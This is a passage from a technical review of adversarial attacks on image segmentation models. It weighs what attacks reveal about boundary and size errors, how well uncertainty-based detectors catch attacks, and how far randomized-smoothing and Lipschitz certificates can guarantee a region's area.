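Boundary scores for attacked images mean little without the scores for the clean images, because the model may have made some of the same edge errors before the attack.

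### Do attacks hit small objects harder?

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) report that small objects are often easier to attack than large ones. They tested 22 adversarially trained models and some ordinary ones on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. They ran ten attacks on each image, with a bound of 8/255, and counted only the most damaging one. The ten included DAG, four attacks from the existing SEA set, and two new attacks that replace PGD's fixed steps with Adam, which adapts the step size.

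The evidence for a size bias comes from two ways of averaging IoU. For class *c* in image *n*, let *TP* be the number of correctly labeled pixels, *FP* the number of pixels wrongly given that class, and *FN* the number missed. With *C* classes and *N* images, the averages are

$$\text{by class} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{\sum_n TP_{cn}}{\sum_n (TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn})}, \qquad \text{by image} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_n\sum_c \frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}}$$

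The usual mIoU pools the pixels of all images to compute an IoU for each class, then averages over the classes. Suppose one photograph contains a bird of 100,000 pixels and another a bird of 1,000 pixels. If an attack erases the small bird from the model's prediction and leaves the large one perfectly segmented, the pooled IoU for birds is still 99%, while the average of the two images' IoUs is 50%.

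The table shows selected results on Pascal VOC, in per cent. Each pair of numbers gives the score on clean images, then the score under the strongest attack. SEA-AT refers to two models of different sizes by Croce and colleagues.

| Model | Training images | Pixel accuracy | mIoU by class | mIoU by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, same design as SEA-AT-Tiny | clean | 93.1 / 0.0 | 72.5 / 0.0 | 73.3 / 0.0 |
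| PSPNet, DDCAT | half attacked | 91.4 / 0.0 | 67.5 / 0.0 | 69.3 / 0.0 |
| PSPNet, SegPGD | all attacked | 79.1 / 46.2 | 23.3 / 5.9 | 36.1 / 13.3 |
| SEA-AT-Tiny | all attacked | 92.8 / 71.8 | 72.1 / 32.8 | 74.1 / 13.2 |
| SEA-AT-Small | all attacked | 93.1 / 70.6 | 73.5 / 32.7 | 75.1 / 12.9 |

Under stronger attacks, every model trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images scored close to zero, even though earlier tests had found such models robust. This included models trained with DDCAT and with the version of SegPGD training that attacks half the images. These results don't show how an object's size affects errors, because the attacks ruined the segmentation of objects of every size.

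Under attack, the two SEA-AT models still score about 33% when results are averaged by class, but only 13% when averaged by image. Halmosi and colleagues infer that these models are robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. In their example pictures, small birds disappear completely from the segmentation, while more of a large bird remains. They do not report scores by object size, which would be the most direct evidence.

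Stray pixels could also produce part of the gap. Suppose the attack leaves a bird intact but makes the model label 50 background pixels as "cat". The cat class then has an IoU of zero in that image. If the average skips classes absent from both the annotation and the prediction, the image's score falls to about 67%. The average by class barely changes, because 50 pixels are few compared with all the cats in the dataset.

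The scores without background pixels are more informative about ordinary errors. On clean images, SEA-AT-Tiny has an mIoU of 79.7% by class and only 42.3% by image when background pixels are left out. The ordinary model of the same design scores almost the same, 80.6% and 43.1%. A large gap therefore exists before any attack, whether small objects or stray labels cause it. Under attack, SEA-AT-Tiny's scores fall to 43.1% and 7.3%, so the by-image score loses a much larger share of its value.

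Even scores by object size would not prove that small objects are more fragile, because an equal shift of the edge costs a small object more IoU. To correct for this, one could convert the IoU of each shrunken region into an approximate shift of its edge. For a roughly round region of area *A*, the shift is

$$t = r\big(1-\sqrt{\mathrm{IoU}}\big), \qquad r=\sqrt{A/\pi}$$

If *t* were the same for small and large regions, arithmetic alone would explain the lower scores of small objects. A larger *t* for small objects would indicate that they are more fragile. The missing small birds do not show that the attack moved their edges farther, because an inward shift of 10 pixels erases a disc with a radius of 10 pixels but leaves one with a radius of 50 pixels with an IoU of 64%.

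### Eroded and dilated masks as probes

*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* offers a different way to look for unreliable edges. Its method, QUAM-SM, leaves the image unchanged and perturbs the network's weights:

1. The trained network segments the image, which gives a reference mask.
2. The method chooses a target mask that differs from the reference.
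3. It adjusts the weights so that the output for this image moves towards the target. A penalty keeps the network's loss on the training images close to its original value.
4. It repeats this for other targets and averages the predictions of the adjusted networks, giving more weight to those that still fit the training data well.

A pixel's total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction. It equals the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions plus the disagreement between them.

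The researchers compared three kinds of target on eye photographs in which seven experts had outlined the optic disc and the cup inside it. They scored each uncertainty map by its correlation with a map of the experts' disagreement.

| Target | Disagreement between networks | Entropy within networks | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All background or all foreground | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Masks from training images | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
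| Reference mask, eroded or dilated | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The higher correlations for eroded and dilated masks suggest that the most uncertain pixels lie along the edge of the predicted region. Likewise, people who outline the same optic disc mostly agree on its centre and differ at its edge.

However, the erosion and dilation may contribute little. The researchers also varied the width of the structuring element, and the correlation for total uncertainty was 0.69 with a width of one pixel, compared with 0.71 for three pixels. A one-pixel element normally leaves a mask unchanged, so nearly all of the improvement over the other targets would come from using the network's own mask rather than from moving its edges.

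The loss in the printed algorithm may explain why an unchanged mask works. The text describes a search that moves the output towards the target, but minimising this loss would push the output away from it. If the code follows the formula, using an unchanged mask as the target moves the output away from the network's first prediction, which is a sensible way to find pixels where that prediction is uncertain.

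The comparison also scores maps against human disagreement rather than the network's errors. A network can be confidently wrong where all seven experts agree, and a map that found such an error would not score higher for it. Comparing the maps with the difference between the network's mask and the experts' majority mask would show whether the method predicts errors. This second comparison should also test a band of fixed width around the predicted outline, because such a band might score well without any search.

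With more search steps, the correlation for total uncertainty on the eye photographs reached 0.79. The prostate test had only seven images, and QUAM-SM's advantage nearly disappeared there. It scored 0.58, compared with 0.57 for test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of the image.

QUAM-SM still supports a limited conclusion about ordinary errors. If networks fit the training data about equally well but draw an edge in different places, the data do not determine where the edge belongs, and at least some of the networks must misplace it. An attack on the image does not support this conclusion, because it shows only how one network responds to unusual input.

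### Robust to snow, vulnerable to attack

*Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against using attacks to predict everyday errors. The study covers 14 semantic segmentation models, tested on Cityscapes with natural and adversarial corruptions that affect only part of the image.

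For the "natural" corruptions, they divided each image into squares and altered about half of them with synthetic snow, a brightness change or random noise. For the attacks, they perturbed one small square in the centre, with a bound of 16/255 or 32/255. They measured pixel accuracy inside and outside the altered squares for natural corruptions, but only outside for attacks, because attacks easily destroy the predictions inside.

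The two SegFormer models, the only transformers in the test, resisted natural corruption best overall. SegFormer-B1 and DeepLabv3 with a ResNet backbone, a convolutional network, both have about 81% accuracy on clean images. With medium-strength noise, SegFormer-B1's accuracy was 60.2% inside the noisy squares and 79.1% outside them, compared with 40.3% and 67.6% for DeepLabv3. With snow and changes in brightness, no model was consistently best inside the altered squares, but the SegFormers were still more accurate outside them.

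The order reversed under attack. Attacking a square of 100 by 100 pixels lowered a SegFormer's accuracy in the rest of the image from 73% to 25% at a perturbation bound of 16/255, and to 17% at 32/255. DeepLabv3 with the ResNet backbone lost much less accuracy.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute both results to the links a transformer makes between distant parts of an image. These links let the model use clean areas to interpret noisy ones, but they also let an attack on the centre of the image change predictions far away. Convolutional networks rely more on nearby pixels, which limits both effects.

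The attack scores are a worst case that no single altered image produces. The researchers ran several attacks on the same square, each aimed at pixels that the earlier ones had failed to change, and counted a pixel as wrong if any attack changed it. With a square of 200 by 200 pixels, using five attacks instead of one raised the SegFormers' relative loss of accuracy from about 60% to 95%. The loss from one attack was already severe, so this way of counting does not explain the vulnerability.

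The comparison has other limits. It included only two SegFormers, which is little evidence for a claim about transformers in general, and the attacks covered a different area from the natural corruptions. The snow was artificial, and pixel accuracy does not show whether regions grew, shrank or split. Still, the results show that the model most resistant to attack is not always the most reliable in bad weather.

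### Which inferences hold?

A successful attack shows that training did not prevent the model from producing a particular wrong region, such as the heart symbol in the X-ray experiments. A failed attempt to resize a segment suggests which limits the model learned, though only for noise of that strength.

The type of error an attack causes is weaker evidence of the errors a model makes anyway, because it depends largely on the attacker's loss function. *Attack-SAM* made masks fill the image or disappear depending on the loss, and neither result is evidence of which error SAM is more likely to make without an attack. Fragments are a partial exception, because attacks not designed to split segments also produce them, and SAM often returns parts of objects even when it isn't attacked.

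Attacks may be more useful for finding the parts of an image where the model is unsure, since low-confidence pixels are easier to flip. It is unclear whether attacking the image finds ordinary errors better than the model's own confidence does, and confidence can be computed without an attack.

A direct test would take a set of unattacked images and measure how much noise an attacker needs to shrink each region by 10% and how much to enlarge it by 10%. If the inference holds, regions that are easy to shrink should more often be too small in the model's ordinary output, and regions that are easy to enlarge should more often be too large. The test would have to compare regions of similar size and shape.

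## Can a wrong size or boundary be detected or ruled out?

Detectors catch many attacks on segmentation models, but two detailed studies of these detectors didn't test any attack that only moves an edge. Certification can guarantee the labels of many pixels, but only against very small perturbations, and often not for pixels along edges. A user therefore can't yet rely on either method to confirm the size of a region. JPEG compression and adversarial training reduce the damage from some attacks but provide no guarantees.

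### What a slightly wrong region can change

A doctor will distrust a lung mask that is in fragments. But a liver mask that is slightly too large still has the position and shape of a liver, and its size may be normal for another patient. A segmented kerb that ends a metre too early looks like a kerb with a driveway. A check for implausible shapes would probably accept both the liver mask and the kerb.

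Errors in size or boundary matter when someone measures the region. Suppose a tumour is a sphere with a radius of 10 mm, and the model draws it with a radius of 9 mm. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the measured volume is 3.05 cm³ instead of 4.19 cm³, which is 27% too small. A patient whose tumour had not changed since the last scan would seem to be responding to treatment.

The same error can hide growth. If a tumour's radius has grown from 10 to 11 mm, its volume has risen by a third. If the new radius is measured 10% too small, at 9.9 mm, the volume seems to have fallen by 3%.

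In a slice through the middle of the tumour, the 9 mm mask still has an IoU of 0.81. If a pixel is 1 mm wide, the edge has moved by one pixel, which is within the usual disagreement between human annotators.

This example is hypothetical, but an attacker can make a change of this size. With full access to the network, Bortsova and colleagues made the segment for every organ in their chest X-rays 20% smaller or larger.

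### Detecting attacks from uncertainty

Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, look for attacks in the probabilities that a model gives to each class. They compute three numbers for every pixel:

- the entropy;
- one minus the largest class probability;
- a measure of how close the two most likely classes are.

They average each number over the image and also include the mean probability of each class. With the 19 classes normally used for Cityscapes, this reduces an image to 22 numbers.

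The simplest detector sets a threshold on the mean entropy. Two others are trained on clean images and flag outliers. The researchers trained the fourth, a logistic regression, on clean images and images altered by one weak attack, then tested it on other attacks. None of the four requires changing the segmentation model.

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) adds a small network that receives the whole entropy map instead of averages, and tests more attacks and models. Together, the two studies cover FGSM, iterative FGSM, PGD, DAG, ALMA prox (which searches for very faint perturbations), a patch attack, and the two universal attacks by Metzen and colleagues. The models include two transformers, SETR and SegFormer, and convolutional networks such as DeepLabv3+.

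The 2024 study correctly classified 89.36% of images as clean or attacked, on average over attacks and models. This figure uses the best of 40 thresholds for each test, but a user has to choose the threshold in advance and would probably do somewhat worse. Detection was weaker on the transformers, where the attacks also changed fewer pixels.

False alarms are another problem in driving. Both studies also measured how many attacks the detectors catch when 5% of clean images raise an alarm. At that rate, a detector checking ten camera images per second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

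### Why some targeted attacks were easier to catch

In the FGSM tests, a targeted attack pushes the prediction for every pixel towards the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. This produces many small segments with very uncertain predictions. An untargeted iterative attack often fills large areas with a few wrong classes, predicted with high confidence, so the mean entropy can fall below that of a clean image.

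An absurd target therefore makes an attack easier to detect. When the target was the layout of a real street, results varied. On DeepLabv3+, the detectors caught DAG and ALMA prox more easily than PGD and the universal attack. Maag and colleagues explain that DAG and ALMA prox left areas of high uncertainty, while under the other two attacks the model predicted most of the false street with confidence. An attacker who resizes a region targets a map nearly identical to the original, which should leave even fewer traces.

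### Would a moved edge raise the alarm?

In the test closest to a moved edge, the attack removed one class by hiding pedestrians from DeepLabv3+. The logistic regression in the 2023 study correctly classified 96.89% of images in this test, even though the attack raised the share of wrong pixels only to about 15%, from 7% on clean images.

An edge attack can change far fewer pixels. Shrinking a disc's radius from 50 pixels to 45 removes about 1,500 pixels, or 0.28% of a 512 by 1024 pixel image, the size used in these tests. Even if the entropy of all these pixels rose from its minimum to its maximum, the image's mean entropy would rise by less than 0.3% of its possible range. The real rise would be smaller because edges are already uncertain in clean images.

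The success in detecting the pedestrian attack may therefore not carry over to attacks on edges. In an example that Maag and Fischer show, the model was very uncertain in the attacked regions, but the noise was strong. Its bound was about 25 on the 0-to-255 scale, about three times the common bound of 8. Fainter noise, computed for a single edge, might leave fewer traces.

Averaging over each segment, or over a band along its edge, would make small changes easier to detect. It would also produce more false alarms, because the detector would check many regions per image.

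A method from 2018, which the two studies mention as the only earlier detector for segmentation, runs the network on random overlapping patches and checks whether the results agree. This may work better against edge attacks. In the X-ray experiments, the heart symbol broke up when the noise was confined to a box around the heart, so cutting an attacked image into patches might also break up the false outline. According to Maag and Fischer, the method's designers tested it only on attacks that impose the segmentation of another image.

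Both studies by Maag and her colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know the detector or doesn't attack it. All the averages are smooth functions of the model's output, so an attacker who knows them could add a term to the loss that keeps them at their values for the unaltered image. Maag and her colleagues cite orthogonal PGD, an attack designed to evade detectors of altered images, but don't test it.

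Newer detectors use the network's internal features. *EGRNet* (2026) presents a small segmentation network that flags attacked images by their intermediate activations, and tests it on nine attacks, including FGSM, universal noise and patches. Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, compare statistics of features from two ResNets. Internal features could reveal an attack even when the final output looks confident and plausible, but this would have to be tested on resized regions.

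### Guaranteeing the label of a pixel

Certification aims to prove that no perturbation up to a stated size can change a prediction. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced a method for this called SegCertify:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation *σ* to each.
2. Run the segmentation model on every copy.
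3. For each pixel, find the most frequent class and test whether its probability exceeds a threshold *τ*, for example 0.75.
4. Return that class if the evidence is strong enough, and abstain otherwise.

The labels that SegCertify returns then stay the same for every perturbation *δ* with

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.25 and *τ* = 0.75, *R* is 0.17. The method corrects for the large number of pixels it tests, so that the chance of even one false guarantee in an image is at most 0.1% in the published tests.

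This works because a small perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. If the model predicts the same class in well over half of the copies, a small shift cannot remove that majority. The guarantee covers this majority vote, not the original model's single prediction, and it doesn't show that the label is correct.

The certificate is still useful if the image has already been attacked. If the user certifies the altered image and the alteration is no larger than *R*, the clean image lies within the guaranteed distance, so the vote on the clean image would give the same labels at the certified pixels.

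The table shows results for 100 images from each of two datasets. The images were reduced to a quarter of their width and height for the model. Pascal Context contains everyday photographs whose contents are labeled using 59 classes.

| Certified size *R* | Cityscapes: abstentions | Cityscapes: accuracy | Cityscapes: mIoU | Pascal Context: abstentions | Pascal Context: accuracy | Pascal Context: mIoU |
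|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no guarantee | 0% | 93% | 60% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| 0.17 | 7% | 84% | 43% | 13% | 33% | 8% |
| 0.41 | 11% | 83% | 42% | 30% | 29% | 1% |
| 0.82 | 20% | 77% | 38% | 61% | 10% | 0% |

The certified perturbations are tiny. *R* limits the total change (the L₂ norm), on a colour scale from 0 to 1. Changing every colour value of a full Cityscapes image by 8/255 is a total change of about 79. An attacker limited to a total of 0.17 can change fewer than 2,000 of the image's 6.3 million colour values by one step out of 255, and a limit of 0.82 allows about 44,000 such changes. The Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack, which imposed other patients' optic discs, used an average total of about 2.5 on much smaller images.

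In the example image that Fischer, Baader and Vechev show, the method abstains where several classes meet, which is where abstentions most hinder measuring a region. They also infer from the scores that the model would have mislabelled many of the pixels on which the method abstains.

### From certified pixels to a region's area

Let *C* be the number of pixels certified as belonging to a class, and *U* the number of pixels without a certificate. For any perturbation within the certified size, the area *A* that the majority vote assigns to the class satisfies

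$$C \le A \le C + U$$

The certified pixels are guaranteed to belong to the region, while any uncertified pixel could fall inside or outside it. For a single object, only the uncertified pixels that could connect to it count towards the upper limit on its size.

Suppose the method certifies everything except a band of 5 pixels on either side of an outline. The limits below follow from geometry.

| Region | Guaranteed minimum | Possible maximum |
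|---|---|---|
| Disc of radius 50 | 81% of its area | 121% |
| Disc of radius 10 | 25% of its area | 225% |
| Sphere of radius 50 | 73% of its volume | 133% |

The last row allows the same error as in the tumour example. An image can therefore have nearly all its pixels certified while the volume remains uncertain by about 30% in either direction. If an open band crosses the middle of a region, the region could also split.

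Fewer abstentions would narrow these limits. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) report in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* that a method that appears to be SegCertify leaves 7% to 39% of pixels open on 200 Cityscapes images, depending on the settings. An improved version from *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) leaves 5% to 28% open. The method that Hashemi and colleagues use for comparison leaves less than 0.1% open.

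That last figure comes from a guarantee, at 99.7% confidence, that at least 99% of randomly drawn perturbations leave the certified pixels unchanged. The guarantee doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% instead of drawing at random. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave a worst-case version for later work.

### One budget for all pixels

Certifying each pixel separately treats every open pixel as if the attacker could change all of them at once. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid this by building networks with a known Lipschitz constant *L*. When the input changes by some amount, the output of such a network changes by at most *L* times as much. If the best class at pixel *i* leads the second best by *m<sub>i</sub>*, flipping that pixel requires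 a perturbation of at least

$$R_i = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The limit on the output applies to all pixels together, so the attacker has to divide one budget among them. An attack of size *ε* can flip at most *N* pixels of a region, where *N* is the largest number for which

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_{(k)}^2 \le \epsilon^2$$

and *R*<sub>(1)</sub>, *R*<sub>(2)</sub> and so on are the region's values in rising order. The region keeps at least its original area minus *N*. If 1,000 edge pixels each have *R<sub>i</sub>* = 0.01, an attack of size 0.1 can flip at most 100 of them, whereas separate certificates would leave all 1,000 open. The same sum over the pixels outside the region, using their lead over the region's class, limits how far it can grow.

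The calculation takes about 0.1 seconds per Cityscapes image, compared with about a minute for SegCertify. At a size of 0.1, it guarantees that 81.8% of all pixels keep a correct label.

The guarantee is much weaker for small regions. The IoU of the "person" class is 47.4% without an attack. The certificate guarantees only that it stays above 31.8% for perturbations of size 0.01, above 11.4% at 0.05 and above 3.8% at 0.1. People fill few pixels, so an attacker can use the whole perturbation budget on them. A high certified accuracy for the image therefore guarantees little about the extent of any one object in it.

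Massena and colleagues also tested the method on endoscopy images of polyps, where a mask that is too small could mean missed tissue. For perturbations of size 0.1, the network is guaranteed to miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels on average, and for size 0.3, no more than 87%. Their table doesn't include the miss rate for clean images, so some of the 61% may be ordinary error. The guarantee can be much stronger for a single image. In one example, the network misses 1% of the polyp, and no perturbation of size 0.25 can raise this above 14%.

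These limits are pessimistic, because the attacker may not be able to produce the worst output that the calculation allows. When the researchers attacked similar networks on photographs of pets, the damage was smaller than the certified limits, and the gap grew with the size of the perturbation. The true risk to a region's area lies between the damage from the attacks and the certified limits.

The networks also lose accuracy in exchange for their guarantees. On Cityscapes, a version tuned for accuracy reached an mIoU of 51.8%, compared with 64.6% for an ordinary network of the same design, and the tuned version was still too fragile to certify usefully. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial, still lists medical segmentation as a promising use because robustness matters so much there.

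This method does not yet work on SAM because SAM's encoder is a transformer, and standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Randomised smoothing needs only a label for each pixel, so it could in principle certify SAM's mask for a fixed click or box, but it would require running the large encoder a hundred times or more for each image.
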